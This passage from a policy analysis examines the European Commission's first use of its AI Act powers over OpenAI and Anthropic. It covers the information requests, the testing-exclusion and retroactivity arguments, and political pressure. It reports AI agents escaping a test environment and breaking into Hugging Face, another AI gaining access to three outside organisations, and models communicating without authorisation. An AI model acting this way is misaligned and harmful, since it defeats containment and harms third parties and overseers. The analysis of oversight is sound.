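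This is a fair answer to the criticism that the AI Office lacks expertise, but a weaker answer to the criticism that it has too few staff. Forty specialists could probably handle the investigation of Company E. They would find it much harder to run three such cases at once while keeping up their dialogues with every other provider. Outside evaluators can help with the testing, but Christoph says few are qualified to assess frontier models, and the AI Office's own staff still have to run the case and defend any decision in court.

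Funding new posts may not be enough to staff the AI Office either. Soon after the duties took effect in August 2025, Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that at least two of the office's staff had left that year for the UK's AI Security Institute. That institute had started with £100 million, more than double the AI Office's €46.5 million, and avoided much of the usual government bureaucracy.

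## The first use of the powers: OpenAI and Anthropic

In July 2026, two OpenAI models left a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, an American platform that hosts AI models and datasets. They were running as AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer without a person directing each step. OpenAI called the breach "unprecedented", according to The Next Web. Anthropic then disclosed that its own AI had gained access to three outside organisations during testing. Fortune (2026) reported the disclosure on 31 July, two days before the Commission's powers took effect.

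### When the requests went out, and to whom

Both companies first gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. The AI Office judged these insufficient and sent requests for information, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a 14 October report by the broadcaster Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Some later coverage, including Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026), says the requests went out in October.

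The Commission had started using these powers in August. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, dates the first requests to 24 August. On 26 August, Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported Virkkunen's confirmation that the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, wrongly dates her confirmation to 29 August.

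The October date probably belongs to a second round, which named OpenAI and Anthropic. *KI-Angriffe* (2026), a 9 October report by the German news agency dpa-AFX, reports that the Commission demanded information from the two companies after the attacks. In November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarised a report that the Commission had asked both for additional details. This request may have been a third round, or the report may have been a fuller account of the second.

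| When | Recipients | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| From 24 August | Some providers of the most advanced models, unnamed | Security, external evaluation and monitoring of use |
| The same week | More than 30 AI companies, unnamed | Copyright and summaries of training data |
| By 9 October | OpenAI and Anthropic | The summer's incidents, including whether they hit organisations in the EU |
| By 24 November | OpenAI and Anthropic | The number of incidents, where the EU was affected, what the companies changed afterwards, and whether new models are harder to monitor |

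It is not certain that OpenAI and Anthropic received a request in August. Huxiu names both, along with Google, but the Commission has not published a list of recipients. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission had not written to every provider, because it had been in close dialogue with some of them for months. OpenAI and Anthropic could be among the providers it did not write to. Neither company immediately replied to Euractiv.

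On 9 October, Virkkunen told the Scientific Panel that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The security questions included whether companies run their models in environments the models cannot break out of. She had earlier told Euractiv that the Commission also wanted to know how companies prevent people, or an AI, from stealing a model. On external evaluation, the Commission asked how much access outside testers get and what companies do with outsiders' safety recommendations.

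According to Bot Mutiny, the panel's experts also said that leading companies were building ever more powerful models with inadequate security and safety practices, and that many incidents might go unreported. The concern about unreported incidents would explain why the Commission later asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, instead of asking only about the ones in the news.

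In a speech in Dublin on 14 October, Virkkunen said that the AI Office "has started enforcing these rules". She did not name any company.

The consequences of not answering are less clear. Mätzler reports that the first requests were titled "Simple request for information". In EU competition law, a company may decline to answer a simple request, though the Commission can fine it for a misleading answer. Euractiv describes a similar arrangement for the AI Act requests, in which the Commission must send a second request before it can fine a company for not answering. Article 101 of the AI Act does not make that distinction, so a provider that ignored the first request would risk a fine.

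On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Stanciuc's account of the report, the proceedings could open in December or be delayed until January. A Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that it had "only sent requests for information" and was "currently assessing the replies received" from both companies. As of 6 December, the Commission had neither opened formal proceedings nor fined any provider under these rules.

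### Does the Act cover a test that goes wrong?

The companies' most obvious defence is that both incidents happened during testing. The Act excludes models made solely for scientific research, but that does little for companies that build models to sell. The exclusion for development and testing before a model reaches the market helps them more, and the Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model also leaves out models used for such work. According to Euronews, the incidents happened before the models were on the EU market.

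Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He said its drafters had not foreseen agents escaping during tests, and that it would be a stretch to treat an escape as putting the agent into service. Zhang Ying, who wrote the commentary on Huxiu, also sees a gap, because the duties to test models and report incidents apply only once a company has placed a model on the market, but thinks there is some room for interpretation.

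Officials speaking anonymously have made the case for applying the Act. One told Euronews, "We won't enforce in the testing phase", but said the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and then affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

The comparison makes sense as policy, but the text of the Act offers little support for it. OpenAI lost control of its agents but did not supply a model to Hugging Face, so the escape itself hardly counts as placing a model on the market. The exclusion for testing has an exception for tests "in real-world conditions", but the Act defines these as trials of a system for its intended purpose, which did not include breaking into another company.

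The Commission has better arguments, one of which concerns internal use. Its 2025 guidelines say that a provider can place a model on the market without releasing it, by using it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. The exemption for other internal uses does not cover models with systemic risk. If a company already relied on an unreleased model to write the code for its commercial products, for example, the Commission could argue that the model was on the market before anyone tested it. This would depend on what else the company was doing with the model, because a test alone is not obviously essential to a product. The argument also rests on guidelines and a recital rather than on an article of the Act.

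Another argument rests on the Commission's rule that versions from the same pre-training run count as one model. If the agents ran on a new version of a model that OpenAI or Anthropic already sold in the EU, that model was already on the market, and the exclusion for pre-market testing would no longer apply. The Next Web identifies one of the two OpenAI models as Sol, the company's flagship. The Commission would need to establish when OpenAI first supplied Sol in the EU, and whether the other model came from the same pre-training run as anything on sale. A request for information would suit this purpose.

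Bloomberg's sources offered a third argument, that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Article 55 covers risks from a model's development as well as from its release and use. In October, Digital Journal's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (2026) reported the EU's position that the Act is powerful enough because it forces companies to assess and mitigate risks. The European Commission says that the rules for models also apply to AI agents and that risk management has to consider how autonomously a model can act.

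The facts may help the Commission here, at least against OpenAI. In its report on the incident, published on 26 August, OpenAI acknowledged several kinds of misbehaviour by its models, including unauthorised communication. According to Huxiu, safety experts found that OpenAI's staff had noticed unusual communications during tests in May but let training continue. If that is right, the Commission could argue that OpenAI did not act on a warning.

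Scannell's objection still applies to a model that never reaches the market. It is much weaker once the provider releases the model, because the provider must then show that it properly assessed the risks, including those it saw during development. The Commission would probably have the strongest case if it focused on what OpenAI and Anthropic did about the escapes before selling the same or similar models in the EU, rather than on the escapes themselves.

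A case under Article 55 also needs a link to the EU, because the article concerns risks at EU level. The Commission has asked both companies whether their incidents affected anyone in the EU. According to Euronews, the OpenAI breach affected Hugging Face customers there. The case against Anthropic would be considerably weaker without such a link, so it matters where the three organisations involved in its incidents were based.

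### Can a fine cover what happened in July?

Even if the Commission wins the argument about testing, both incidents happened in the year when model providers had duties but the Commission could not fine them. Christoph and Soares both write about that gap, but neither discusses whether the Commission can later fine providers for what they did during it.

The Commission probably cannot fine a model provider for conduct in July. Article 49 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights bars a heavier penalty than the one that applied at the time of the offence, and the Court of Justice has applied this principle to competition fines. The Commission had no power to fine model providers in July, so almost any fine for that month would be heavier than the penalty that applied then.

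The Commission could reply that the companies had known since 2024 that fines were coming. In *Dansk Rørindustri* (2005), the Court of Justice let the Commission apply a tougher method of calculating fines to an older cartel, because its members could have foreseen the change. But that case is quite different from one in which the Commission had no power to fine at all. The Commission could already fine cartels when the members formed theirs, and the new method stayed within the existing cap.

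OpenAI and Anthropic signed the Code of Practice, so they would certainly also cite the Commission's promise of leniency during the first year. A court might not apply that promise to a serious security failure.

The Commission could fine a company for a breach that continued after 2 August. Suppose a company contained its test models so poorly that it broke Article 55. If it fixed the problem on 25 July, a fine looks very unlikely. If the breach continued until 15 September, the Commission could fine the company for the six weeks after 2 August, and the events of July would serve as evidence that it knew about the risk.

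A July incident could also lead to a reporting failure in the later period. The Code gives signatories five days to send a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach, and up to 60 days after resolving it to send a final one. A final report on the Hugging Face breach could therefore fall due in August or later. If the reporting duty applied to that incident, a missing or seriously incomplete report would be a new failure, for which the Commission could fine the provider.

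None of this stops the Commission from investigating. EU courts normally apply new procedural rules as soon as they take effect, even to older events, so the Commission can ask about events in July and May. If a provider gave a false answer in October, the offence would date from that answer rather than from the earlier events.

### The pressure on the Commission

Before the powers took effect, researchers and civil-society groups wrote an open letter to Virkkunen and Commission President Ursula von der Leyen. They urged the Commission to use the powers "with confidence and resolve" and argued that the regime's credibility depended on penalties in appropriate cases. Touzet, whose organisation SaferAI was behind the letter, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. The six months end in early February 2027.

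The summer's incidents brought sharper criticism. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, said that Europe had met the Hugging Face breach with silence. Brando Benifei, who had steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the breach from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). Euractiv has reported that OpenAI notified the EU of the breach under the Act. Both accounts can be true if the notification came after the blog post. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament from von der Leyen's party, said enforcement was "not on the level" he would like, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026).

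In November, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, joined by two members of Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, sent a second letter, this time to the EU's heads of government. They wanted the Commission to follow its requests with model evaluations and, where necessary, fine companies and remove models from the market. They also noted that the most demanding duties rely on what companies say about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check those claims. This is a fair criticism of the procedure so far, since the Commission has been assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's own written replies.

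The Commission's record under the Digital Services Act suggests that it may act quickly at first and then slow down. The law's duties for the largest platforms began in August 2023, and the Commission opened formal proceedings against X within months. Cases against TikTok, AliExpress and Meta followed. Christoph notes that none of these early proceedings led to a fine in the first year, but he argues that they made platforms take compliance more seriously. The Commission issued the first fine, €120 million against X, in December 2025, about two years after opening the case.

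If the Commission opens proceedings against OpenAI or Anthropic by January, it will have moved about as fast as it did against X, but at greater legal risk. X was plainly a platform operating in the EU, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic can argue that the Act did not apply to their tests. The Digital Services Act team also had more staff and years of experience from competition cases. A defeat in court over the first AI Act fine could narrow the Commission's powers in every later case, which is a good reason to spend a few more weeks on the replies.

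The Commission faces pressure from the United States not to fine American companies. In July, it announced a fine of €890 million for Google under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on the market power of large platforms. President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". A fine for OpenAI or Anthropic, which are also American, could provoke the same response. In the autumn, Virkkunen acknowledged Washington's opposition to international AI rules but said that the EU would keep enforcing its own.

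American pressure may be weaker in these two cases than in Google's. Bot Mutiny cites an Axios report that the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection law, demanded documents on safety incidents from both OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October, the day Virkkunen spoke in Dublin. The US government would find it awkward to call the European questions an attack on American business while its own regulator asks similar ones. Democrats also won both chambers of Congress in November, and Uuk reports that the EU hopes this will make a global agreement on AI easier. But the president still controls trade policy, and his threat over Google shows how he might respond.

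### What the companies have had to do, and what they could lose

OpenAI and Anthropic have already had to explain their internal safety work to the Commission, which can fine them for misleading answers. The Commission's questions go well beyond the two incidents, and the companies have had to explain how they changed their risk assessments, security and safety practices. The Commission now has their written answers. If either company has a similar accident, the Commission can compare what that company promised with what it did.

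The companies have said little in public about the EU's questions, and neither replied immediately to Bloomberg's request for comment in December. OpenAI has said more about the breach, which it described as a warning shot in its August report, according to Huxiu. A legal non-profit has sued OpenAI in California, alleging that the agents broke the state's computer-crime law. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". Hugging Face has not publicly sought to hold OpenAI liable and is working with it to repair the damage, so efforts to hold OpenAI to account are coming mostly from regulators and outside groups.

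The most visible risk for the two companies is a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover, but the doubts about testing and about events before August make it hard for the Commission to impose a large fine for the incidents alone. Limits on how the companies develop models could harm them more. If the Commission's reading of the Act prevails, a company that wants to use a powerful model internally may have to assess its systemic risks, secure it and report serious incidents months before the model goes on sale. OpenAI and Anthropic might also accept binding commitments on containment to end a case early, which the Commission could then use as a template for what it asks of Google, Meta and others.

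If the companies' reading prevails, the EU would have little control over frontier models when their developers know least about them. American states have begun to address the same gap. Huxiu notes that an Illinois law explicitly covers model development, and that California counts the compute from retraining towards its threshold. In both states, though, the main disclosure duties begin when a company deploys a model. The checks on earlier work are mostly risk assessments of internal use and yearly outside audits.
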